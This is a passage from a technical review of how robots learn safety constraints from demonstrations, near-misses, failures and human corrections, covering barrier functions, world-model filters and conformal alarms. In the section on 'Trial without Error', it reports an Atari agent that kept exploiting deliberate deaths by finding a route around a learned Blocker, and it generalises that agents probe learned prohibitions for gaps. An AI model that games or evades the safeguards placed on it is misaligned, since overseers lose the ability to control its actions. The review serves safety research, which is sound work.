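The system also passes through states between the recorded ones, so checking h at the data points is not enough. Robey and colleagues cover the gaps with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much h can change per unit of distance. Suppose h is at least 0.5 at every data point, the constant is 4, and no point in the region is more than 0.1 from the nearest data point. Then h can fall by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 between data points, so it is at least 0.1 everywhere in the region. If that distance were 0.2, h could fall to −0.3, and the guarantee would fail. Similar calculations apply to the points in the unsafe layer and to the condition on the expert's actions.

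As with grids, the number of points needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. For example, if a region measures 1 along each dimension, a data point at the centre of every cell of side 0.2 puts the whole region within 0.1 of the data, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. That takes 5² = 25 points in two dimensions and 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, in ten. Halving the distance to 0.05 in ten dimensions would multiply the number of points by 1,024. Robey and colleagues note that experts tend to use only a small part of the space, which reduces the amount of data needed. The guarantee then also covers a smaller region.

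Even with enough data, the calculation shows only that h is positive between the data points, not that those places are safe. If a narrow hole in the floor lies between two demonstrated paths, h stays positive there because the recordings contain no sign of the hole. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all the balls around the data lie within the true safe region. A designer can shrink the balls or leave out data near the edge of that region, but has to know roughly where the edge is to do so.

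### Imperfect models and camera images

The method also needs exact knowledge of the state and the dynamics, which real robots rarely have. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) requires only approximate models with known limits on their errors. It adds a margin to the barrier condition so that the condition holds for every state and every version of the dynamics within those limits. Less accurate models need a larger margin, which leaves the controller fewer permitted actions.

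They also changed how the learner chooses its unsafe examples, because sampling a layer around the data is difficult in many dimensions. Their algorithm labels the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, identifying them by how rarely they are among the nearest neighbours of other states. In their driving experiments, the researchers set the algorithm to label 40% of the demonstrated states as unsafe, even though these states were known to be safe.

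The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator. The expert was a conventional steering controller, and the data came from a left turn on one course. With exact measurements of the car's state, the learned barrier function kept the car in its lane on that course. On a second course, which the data did not cover, one run ended in a collision.

In the camera version, a neural network estimated the car's distance from its intended path using the dashboard image, while the car still received its speed and heading directly. The researchers assumed, rather than proved, a maximum estimation error of 0.1. The car's performance fell further behind that of the expert, which had exact measurements. The theory also assumes that each image corresponds to only one state, which fails if two states look identical but only one is dangerous.

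### Learning from one class of examples

One-class classification draws a boundary around examples of a single class, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from examples of both safe and dangerous states. For example, if a machine's recorded temperatures all lie between 60 and 70 °C, a one-class method would flag a reading of 90 °C even with no faults in its training data.

This warning can come too late for a moving system. A car, for example, may be in a familiar state but moving too fast to avoid an unfamiliar one. The learner therefore needs a set of familiar states that the system can stay within. Barrier functions address this problem.

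Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, combine the two ideas. Their demonstrations may come from different tasks and need not be optimal, but they must not contain any state from which failure is already unavoidable. The method creates its own unsafe examples in three steps:

1. A neural network learns which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state.
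2. At each demonstrated state, the algorithm draws random actions and keeps those that the network considers unlikely.
3. A model of the dynamics predicts where each unlikely action would lead one step later, and the algorithm labels that state unsafe.

A second network then learns a barrier function that separates these states from the demonstrated ones. The method compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers called a latent state. In two simulated tasks, the filter kept the system closer to the demonstrations and made it safer. Unlike Robey and colleagues, Castañeda and colleagues do not prove that the result is a valid barrier function. Their training only penalises violations of the conditions at the sampled states.

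Labelling states as unsafe because unlikely actions lead to them can also contradict the data. If the demonstrations lie close together, an action that is unusual in one recorded state may lead directly to another recorded state, which is then labelled both safe and unsafe.

### Filters inside a world model

Some failures are hard to describe in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. A camera can easily show that the sweets have spilled, but it is hard to write down which movements will make them spill.

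Their filter relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into latent states and predicts how actions will change them. A classifier learns from labelled images to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has already happened. The filter then calculates a safety value from the equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will encounter from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the robot has failed or can no longer avoid failing, so the states with negative values form an estimate of the backward reachable tube. The filter learns these values from imagined trajectories and overrides an action when the value gets too close to zero.

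Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 for detecting danger, where 1 would mean no missed dangers and no false alarms. Their filter also reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. However, the filter needed examples of the failures it was meant to prevent, and the researchers acknowledge that any assurance holds only within the robot's own representation of the world.

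That representation can be badly wrong in places the training data do not cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the real car drive in.

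Their method, UNISafe, treats such uncertainty as a failure in its own right. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, u. The networks tend to agree on familiar transitions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The score for a state becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. The filter therefore steers away from known failures, from states where the model's predictions are unreliable, and from states that lead unavoidably to either.

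Seo and colleagues choose ε using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from data held back during training. This guarantees that familiar trajectories will rarely trigger a false alarm. It does not limit how often a dangerous, unfamiliar transition will pass as familiar, because the researchers have no examples of such transitions to use in setting the threshold.

In one test, the simulated car had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its area. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered them. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones, but raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the latter figure to 43%. A method that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states, because the world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions.

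In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories. The table shows the results, in per cent, from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
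| Trained on successes only | 71 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, random variation also counted as uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The filter trained only on successful trajectories did slightly better than the one that used information about failures but not uncertainty. Using both reduced failures to 20%, but the filter intervened far more often. The last version also counted the ordinary randomness of the task as uncertainty. It prevented a few more failures, but the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of the runs.

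Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot playing Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty.

Later methods try to make these filters smoother or more robust. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the abrupt switch to a backup action with a gradual correction, and tests it on the Skittles task. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This can help when the world changes after training, but the filter can react only after it detects an error. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) prepares the filter for errors by perturbing the predictions during training. The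 survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes latent filters as indispensable in practice, even though they lack strict guarantees.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

One objection to all these methods is that most unfamiliar states are probably harmless. For example, a robot that has seen only the left half of a room has no evidence that the right half is unsafe.

A control engineer can accept this and still keep the robot on the left, because the filter doesn't have to identify the dangers on the other side correctly as long as the robot can do its job without going there. The approach therefore suits a factory robot that repeats a few movements better than a household robot that encounters new objects every day. In the car test, too, UNISafe recognised 93% of the safe states only because the demonstrations had covered nearly all the safe ground.

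Avoiding unfamiliar states is not always the cautious choice. Suppose a lorry blocks the lane that a car has always used, and the only way around it is across an empty verge that no demonstration has crossed. If the car is too close to stop, it must either hit the lorry, which is a known failure, or enter an unfamiliar state. In UNISafe, the factor κ helps determine which of the two gets the worse score, but the demonstrations provide no information about what κ should be. If the car can still stop, it could wait and ask a person for help.

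A better response to the objection is to find out why the expert never visited a state. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and has a reference controller, which steers toward the expert's goal without accounting for safety. If this controller would lead to a state that the expert avoids, the learner has reason to consider that state dangerous.

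The training is a version of Kim, Swamy and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint. Here the policy is the reference controller with a filter that blocks actions violating the current constraint. After the last round, the constraint network labels states from unfiltered runs of the reference controller as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm trains a barrier function on the labels. Yang and Sibai justify these labels with Qadri and colleagues' theorem about backward reachable tubes.

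The table shows results from tests of the method on four simulated systems. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or another failure, followed by the percentage that reached the goal. The last column gives the results for a barrier function trained with the true labels.

| System | Lindemann and colleagues | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
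| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Castañeda and colleagues' method also did badly on the quadrotor, a small drone, which crashed in 65.7% of runs and reached its goal in 2.8%. The comparison gives Yang and Sibai's method an advantage, because only theirs uses the reference controller to decide which states are unsafe. But it suggests that knowing what the expert was trying to do is very valuable.

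The new method still crashed the drone in 17.1% of runs. Training it without a time-saving shortcut reduced this to 9.3%. The results also depended heavily on the threshold at which the constraint network labels a state unsafe. This threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing it by testing different values, but to count failures in those tests, a designer must already be able to recognise them.

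The method still classifies some safe states as unsafe. In the point robot's test, the demonstrations stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the network also classified open ground further away as unsafe. The method also prohibits safe states when the expert takes needless detours.

### Familiar-looking states can be dangerous

A filter that avoids only unfamiliar states gives no protection against a dangerous state that looks like a safe one. This failure is worse for safety than avoiding a safe state because it looks unfamiliar.

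*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed 85% of the time with only the ordinary camera.

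A simple classifier that used the ordinary camera's images was right about overheating 87% of the time, compared with 97% for infrared. These figures understate the difference, because even a poor classifier could score well when most of the images were safe. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, the accuracies were 63% for the ordinary camera and 98% for infrared.

In another experiment, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. An ordinary camera can show a spill but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

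As with the greenhouse fuse, more recordings of the same kind would not help, and a test for unfamiliarity detects little when the image is ordinary. The researchers improved safety by using the infrared sensor during training, though the robot had only the ordinary camera afterwards. For the bottle, they made the filter more cautious to allow for the model's poor predictions. Both changes also made the robot more conservative, and both required somebody to know that heat or the bottle's contents mattered.

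Even if the camera records a hazard, the world model may discard it when it compresses the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe examples a filter must reject as a result. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the fraction of safe examples that are in a cell with at least one dangerous example. If 150 out of 1,000 safe examples are in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least 15% of the safe examples to reject every dangerous one.

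One study compared three ways of adding safety information to a world model for a simulated navigation task. The best was a separate network that took the original images as input and was trained only on safety labels. It had the lowest overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Such a network can recover details that the world model discarded, provided the camera recorded them.

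Mootz and colleagues also use conformal prediction, but they set the threshold from dangerous examples, so it limits how often the filter accepts a dangerous action. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 dangerous examples, which safe demonstrations do not contain, and the limit holds only if future dangers come from the same distribution as those examples.

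## Learning from failures, near-misses and human interventions

Safe recordings contain no examples of what the learner must avoid, so it has to infer the boundary from an assumption about the expert or from distance to familiar states. Some researchers conclude that the learner also needs cases in which something went wrong or nearly did. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, write that incident-free driving data offer little guidance near the limits of safe driving. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) adds that a recorded manoeuvre shows one good action but few of the similar actions that would be unsafe. A path close to the expert's can still be unsafe in the same traffic.

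Zhang and colleagues simulate violations instead of using real failures, but their inference needs a known reward and a nearly optimal expert. Recorded crashes are evidence of danger whatever the driver wanted, but it is difficult to get enough of them.

### What a near-miss adds

Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set, such as the gap between a car and a tree. The margin of an episode is the smallest value that ℓ reaches:

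m = min over t of ℓ(sₜ)

An episode was a failure if m is zero, and a near-miss if m is above zero but below a small threshold that the designer chooses.

The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the learner is not given this distance. In its demonstrations, careful drivers all start braking 80 metres or more from the tree, so the point of no return could be anywhere below 80 metres. Another driver brakes at 41 metres and stops just short of the tree, which rules out everything above 41 metres. If the data also show that this driver braked as hard as possible and had one metre to spare, the learner can calculate the 40 metres exactly.

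An interruption labels a state and an action together. Suppose a car is heading for a tree at 20 m/s, and a passenger pulls the emergency brake at 41 metres because the driver has not reacted. The car stops safely, so the state was still recoverable, but the passenger has marked the driver's choice to carry on at that speed as dangerous. A learner that applies the label only to the state will forbid being 41 metres from a tree at 20 m/s, which is slightly too cautious.

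*Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025) notes that near-misses are also more common than accidents, and argues that developers of self-driving cars should use them more.

The term "near miss" has an older meaning in artificial intelligence. Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from examples built from toy blocks. An arch was two upright blocks supporting a third. A near miss was an arrangement that failed to be an arch because of one small difference. If the uprights touched, the program inferred that an arch needs a gap between them. If the third block lay on the ground, it inferred that the uprights must support it. An arrangement with several differences would have been much less useful, because the program could not have determined which one mattered.

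Winston used "near miss" for an example whose description almost fits the concept, while roboticists use it for an event that came physically close to failure. Winston's sense is more useful when the kind of hazard is unknown. For example, two trips down the same street at the same speed, one on a dry day and one that ends with the engine stalled in deep water, would show that water matters, provided the learner records water depth.

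### Blocking the dangerous action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a learner could rely on interruptions alone. They trained software agents to play three Atari games while a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person replaced the action with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

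The games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. They chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many other failures, such as losing a point in Pong, result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, so a supervisor who waits until the danger is obvious will intervene too late.

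Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker supervised them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Penalties alone did not work. A comparison agent was still penalized after the person left, but nothing blocked its actions, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent stopped incurring the penalty and then forgot it, much as a constraint network can forget an obstacle without Peng and Billard's stored examples. The probability the agent assigned to a catastrophic action sometimes rose from one in a billion to 0.3.

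Blocking worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling with the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data contained few similar positions. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision.

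The same failure can occur with any learned prohibition. An agent that gains from a forbidden outcome will keep trying variations, so it will find and repeatedly exploit a gap that random tests would almost never hit.

Saunders and colleagues also calculated the cost in human time:

hours = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. The Blocker needed 120 attempted catastrophes, which took about four and a half hours to collect. Learning from an agent's mistakes takes longer as the agent behaves better. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe, and collecting 120 at that rate would take 110 days.

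### Setting an alarm from a few stopped runs

The method in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer examples and less from the supervisor. A person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe, but doesn't have to steer or suggest a better action. The method keeps the last state of each stopped run and sounds an alarm whenever the robot later comes too close to one of them.

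Conformal prediction determines what counts as too close. Suppose there are N stopped runs and the alarm may miss at most a fraction ε of future failures. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each recorded failure, find the distance to the nearest other recorded failure.
2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest and take number k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
3. Use that distance as the alarm radius around every recorded failure.

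Suppose a supervisor has stopped a robot at 10, 11, 13 and 17 metres along a corridor. The distances from these stops to the nearest other stop are 1, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For a miss rate of 40%, k is 3, so the radius is 2 metres and the alarm covers the stretch from 8 to 19 metres. For a miss rate of 20%, k is 4, so the radius is 4 metres and the alarm covers the stretch from 6 to 21 metres.

The argument uses only symmetry. If the next failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is no more likely than any of them to be the most isolated. With 19 recorded failures it is one of 20, so an alarm with the largest possible radius misses it at most one time in 20. A 5% miss rate therefore needs 19 failures, and a 1% rate needs 99. With fewer, k is larger than N, so the list has no kth distance. Mootz and colleagues' filter needs 19 dangerous examples for the same reason.

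These are counts of failures, so the number of runs needed depends on how often the robot fails.

| Highest miss rate | Failures needed | Expected runs if half fail | Expected runs if 1 in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 38 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 99,000 |

The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of recordings, so an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate. It also counts an alarm in the last state as a warning, which helps only if the supervisor stopped the recorded runs early enough to leave time to react. It sets no limit on false alarms. To reduce those, Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest failure. When they used only the distance from safe states, the method performed poorly, because a harmless new starting position can be far from every recorded safe run. This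 supports the objection that filters based only on familiarity forbid too much.

In one simulation, a drone that did not know where the obstacles were crashed in 52% of its runs. With an alarm based on 25 crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test runs ended in a collision, but the alarm went off often. In another simulation, one of the researchers watched 200 flights by a camera-guided drone and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. Alarms based on 30 of these stopped flights stayed within the permitted miss rate on average.

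Using the alarm to improve behaviour is harder. When the drone's planner treated the alarm region as an obstacle, the drone still crashed in 32% of runs. The new planner made different mistakes, mostly at the corners of obstacles, which the recorded failures did not cover. Leaving the planner alone until an alarm and then steering towards the nearest successful run reduced crashes to 14%.

### When the next failure is of a new kind

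The symmetry argument does not hold if future failures differ from past ones. Suppose a tenth of future failures come from a hazard that no recording contains, and the alarm never detects them. If the alarm misses 5% of the familiar failures, it misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%, of all failures.

Feldman and colleagues tested this in a room with pillars in both halves. They recorded 25 crashes from flights that started in one half only. The alarm missed more crashes as more of the later flights started in the other half, where the drone hit different pillars. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started in the other half, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5% regardless of how the later flights were divided between the halves. The method can therefore still work when a known hazard becomes more common, but each hazard must appear in the data at least a few times.

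Better features can make a new hazard resemble an old one. Feldman and colleagues suggest describing obstacles relative to the robot instead of by their position in the room, so that a robot could learn that flying under any table is dangerous. This would help when a hazard's location is unknown, but not when the hazard looks nothing like the recorded ones.

### Corrections that give only a direction

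A supervisor who says "lower" gives more information than one who only says "stop". Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use the direction of a correction and ignore its size, because people often push too hard or too gently.

Their robot plans a short way ahead, subject to a constraint of the form

φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

Here ξ is the planned trajectory, the φs are known features, and the learner has to find the r weights θ. At first, any combination of weights within a large box is possible. Suppose a drone is heading for the top edge of a gate and the user presses "down". The learner then discards the weights under which moving down would have made the plan worse, taking both the task and the danger into account. It also discards the weights under which the plan was already unsafe, which assumes that people correct a robot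 while its plan is still safe.

For its next attempt, the robot uses weights near the centre of the remaining region, so that any correction will cut off a large piece. Xie and colleagues prove that each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights. Shrinking the region a thousandfold therefore takes at most 10 corrections with two weights and 66 with ten. In a simulated pendulum task with computer-generated corrections, the method needed about 12 corrections, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240.

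Fifteen volunteers then taught robots in three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, guiding a drone through a gate and moving a robot arm through a slot, they succeeded in 89% of trials, with about 16 corrections per success. In the third, a real arm had to pour water into a sink while moving past it, and they succeeded in 84% of trials, with about 7 corrections. The researchers kept the watering pot sealed during teaching so that early mistakes spilled nothing.

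The drone learned only part of the gate because all its targets were above the opening. It always approached too high, so nearly all the corrections concerned the top edge. Xie and colleagues note that it would fail if a new target were below the gate. Corrections, like demonstrations, give information only about places the task takes the robot.

The method can sometimes detect that its assumptions are wrong. If no weights in the box fit what the user wants, the robot's estimate drifts to the edge of the box. In a test where the researchers deliberately made the box too small, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections. A missing feature might show up in a similar way, as corrections that no weights can explain, but the researchers did not test this. Even then, the algorithm would not identify which feature to add.

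### Learning from runs that people rejected

Sometimes nobody was there to interrupt the bad runs, but somebody can pick them out afterwards. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses two collections of recordings, one small and one large. The runs in both did the task well, but those in the small collection broke the safety rules badly, for example by driving fast through red lights, while those in the large one varied in safety. Neither collection includes rewards or labels showing which steps were dangerous.

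OSIL trains a neural network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1, and adds these up to get a total C for each run, with later steps counting slightly less. The probability that a rejected run is worse than a run from the mixed collection is then

exp(C_rejected) / (exp(C_rejected) + exp(C_mixed))

Totals of 3 and 2, for example, give a probability of 73%. Training raises this probability over many pairs, so steps typical of the rejected runs get a high predicted cost. Some mixed runs are as dangerous as the rejected ones, but the comparison only has to be right on average. A second network then learns to imitate the mixed collection while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost.

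Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with areas to avoid. It was about as safe as a method that had the true rewards and costs, and they put its advantage over the best competing method at nearly 2.8 times. As they reduced the number of rejected runs from 50 to 5 in one navigation task, performance fell steadily, because a few bad runs show only some of the ways to go wrong.

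Both collections contain only successful runs, which removes one misleading clue. If the rejected runs had also been slow or clumsy, the network could have learned to penalise clumsiness. Other coincidences can still mislead it. If every driver who ran a red light in the data was on the same street, the network may learn to penalise driving on that street. Winston's near misses avoided this problem because each differed from a good example in only one respect. OSIL's final training objective also balances imitation against predicted cost without setting a fixed limit, so it has the weaknesses of any penalty method.

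A run that fails at its task is a different sort of negative example. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sets out for point B and ends up at point C. Earlier methods treat this as a successful trip to C and ignore the failure to reach B. The paper's method, GCSL-NF, makes the agent more likely to repeat these actions when C is the goal, and less likely when B is the goal and C is far from it. The agent learns to measure this distance from how states follow one another in its experience. This makes better use of failed attempts, but "failure" here means missing a target, so a robot that injures someone on its way to B still counts as successful.

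### Training robots and cars on failures

Adding crashes to a training set does not by itself make a robot safer. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot with a laser scanner to reach targets without hitting anything. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the robot collided in 12.3% of simulated runs when it learned from successes only, and in 14.8% when it learned from both successes and collisions. The increase is within the variation between training runs, but there is no sign of a benefit.

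The researchers attribute this to the fact that a successful run shows what to do, while a collision shows only what to avoid. Their method therefore uses collisions to lower the estimated value of dangerous actions, but lets the robot imitate only successful runs. They report that this consistently reduced collisions without reducing the success rate, including in new surroundings and on other robots. The hazard was always a solid object that the scanner could detect.

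*LEAF* (2026) tested an even simpler approach with two large robot models. The researchers added the word "success" or "failure" to the instructions for each recorded run, then told the trained robot to aim for success. The models learned only a limited amount from the failures. In the cases the researchers inspected, the robot made a small error, ended up in a situation the demonstrations barely covered, and could not recover.

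A robot can also appear safer because it fails at its task more often. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm receives a penalty whenever it or an object is too close to a stove or candle. In at least 42 of the 50 starting positions for each task, the object was already too close, so the arm had to enter the penalised area to pick it up. In one task, a trial controller that pulled the arm away reduced the penalty, but the success rate fell from 48% to 8%. The researchers decided not to train on its behaviour.

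The clearest improvement on a real robot comes from *WAtcher* (2026), which adds a learned safeguard that predicts what will happen next. The researchers staged three hazards for a robot arm: a bottle in its path, a cup near the edge of a table and an approach that was too low. Without the safeguard, 43 of 60 runs led to a hazard; with it, 6 of 60 did. Completed tasks rose from 18 to 44, so the safeguard did not reduce hazards simply by keeping the robot still. But the researchers had adapted the safeguard using staged hazards, so these results do not show how it would handle a different kind of hazard.

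Real crashes are harder to collect for cars, so Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, simulated them. They used a language model to turn written descriptions of crashes into simulated traffic, and kept 1,902 scenes with a crash that at least one path would have avoided. Because a crash does not show what the driver should do instead, they simulated a fixed list of possible paths in every scene and trained the planner to predict each path's scores for safety, progress and comfort. The planner performed 56% better than earlier planners in dangerous scenes, and its ordinary driving did not suffer. However, the 200 test scenes were a random sample from the same generated collection as the 1,702 training scenes.

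Patrikar and colleagues instead use written reports of real crashes. Their system rewrites each report from the driver's point of view and looks up similar cases before choosing an action. On a standard driving benchmark, the share of preferred actions that it recognised rose from 24% to 53%. Using past crashes creates no further risk, but the method depends on finding a relevant report.

None of these results shows better safety on a kind of hazard that was absent from training. Some show that learning carries over to new layouts, which is valuable, but in those tests only the locations of the obstacles are unknown.

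### Who notices, who pays and who decides

Near-misses enter the data only if somebody notices them. A person watching ordinary video of the pan of wax in Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy's experiment could easily have let it overheat. In Feldman and colleagues' method, a run that nobody stops counts as safe, and after an alarm the drone steers towards such runs. It could therefore steer towards a hazard that nobody noticed. Instruments can help, because Feldman and colleagues allow automatic labels during training from information that the robot will not have later, such as readings from a thermometer in the pan.

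Some failures are too damaging to collect even once. Simulation, sealed watering pots and old accident reports can provide examples with less damage, but only for hazards that someone has thought to simulate or has already suffered. A supervisor can also prevent damage by stepping in early, if the danger is visible in time and develops slowly enough for a person to react. The lack of real failures is therefore a stronger objection to learning from failures when the hazard is a rare, sudden disaster than when it is spilled water or scraped paint.

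Interventions also reflect the supervisor's beliefs, which may be wrong. Xie and colleagues found that mistaken corrections were the main reason their volunteers failed. A single early correction of "up" instead of "down" could rule out the right answer, and later corrections could not restore it. They also suspect that volunteers without experience of real robots were too cautious to correct the arm effectively.

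People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. One person may accept a drone flying low over a table, and another may not. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate alarm from each supervisor's stops and checking how many of the other supervisor's stops it covers. If the alarms do not match, the robot can obey both. This check reveals differences of opinion, but it does not reveal hazards that neither supervisor knows about.

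## Keeping the uncertainty and asking for help

Most of the methods described so far produce a single boundary between safe and dangerous, even when other boundaries would fit the data just as well. A learner can instead keep every boundary that fits, look for actions that are safe under all of them, and ask for help when it can't find any. The argument for this is that a record of safe behaviour, however long, can't establish what is dangerous in places it doesn't cover. Unlike methods in which a supervisor interrupts the robot, this approach requires the robot to decide when it needs help.

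### A route that is safe on both maps

The walker on the three-by-three grid started in the middle square of the left column, then went up, along the top row, and down to the middle of the right column. An apprentice now starts from the same square and has to reach the bottom right corner. Suppose only two maps fit what the apprentice has seen. Both mark the centre as forbidden, but one also marks the bottom middle square and the other the bottom left.

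The short route takes three steps along the bottom row and crosses a forbidden square on either map. The long route takes five steps, following the walker over the top and then going down one square further. It is safe on both maps, so the apprentice can take it without finding out which map is right.

This stops working if all eight maps from the original example are still possible. The corner itself is forbidden on half of them, so no route to it is certain to be safe. If the maps are equally probable, the long route is safe with probability 1/2 and the short one with probability 1/8. The apprentice can still walk to the middle of the right column, which is safe on every map, and from there look at the corner or ask about it.

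Real robots are usually in the second situation. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* gives the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where no path is certain to be safe unless the demonstrations have touched each of the many constraints around it. The method in that paper therefore plans with probabilities, in four steps:

1. It finds every constraint of a given form that satisfies the KKT conditions for the demonstrations. To do this, it looks for the largest box of parameter values that all fit, sets that box aside, and repeats until nothing is left.
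2. It starts from a prior belief about the constraint, removes everything that does not fit, and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. It plans a path that is safe with at least a chosen probability. Alternatively, it looks for the safest path, or for the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety.
4. As the robot moves, the method removes constraints that contradict what the sensors find, and plans again.

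In one simulation, a drone carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size, after a single demonstration. With this method, the drone broke the constraints 0.54 times per run on average, compared with 1.30 times for a planner that sampled possible constraints and satisfied as many as it could, and 9.10 times for one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden. In a simulated maze, where the drone could see obstacles within two metres, the method's average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that required guaranteed safety.

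The method can also detect when the assumed obstacle shape is wrong. A simulated arm reaching around a shelf hit an unmodelled box. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain the demonstrations, the free space the arm had crossed and the collision, so the method added a second obstacle and found another way round. This correction required a collision, which is acceptable when the arm only bumps lightly against a shelf. The maze planner avoided even that by staying out of states from which a collision was inevitable. Learning from collisions does not help with a hazard that the sensors detect only on contact and that does permanent damage.

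### Beliefs with a stated confidence

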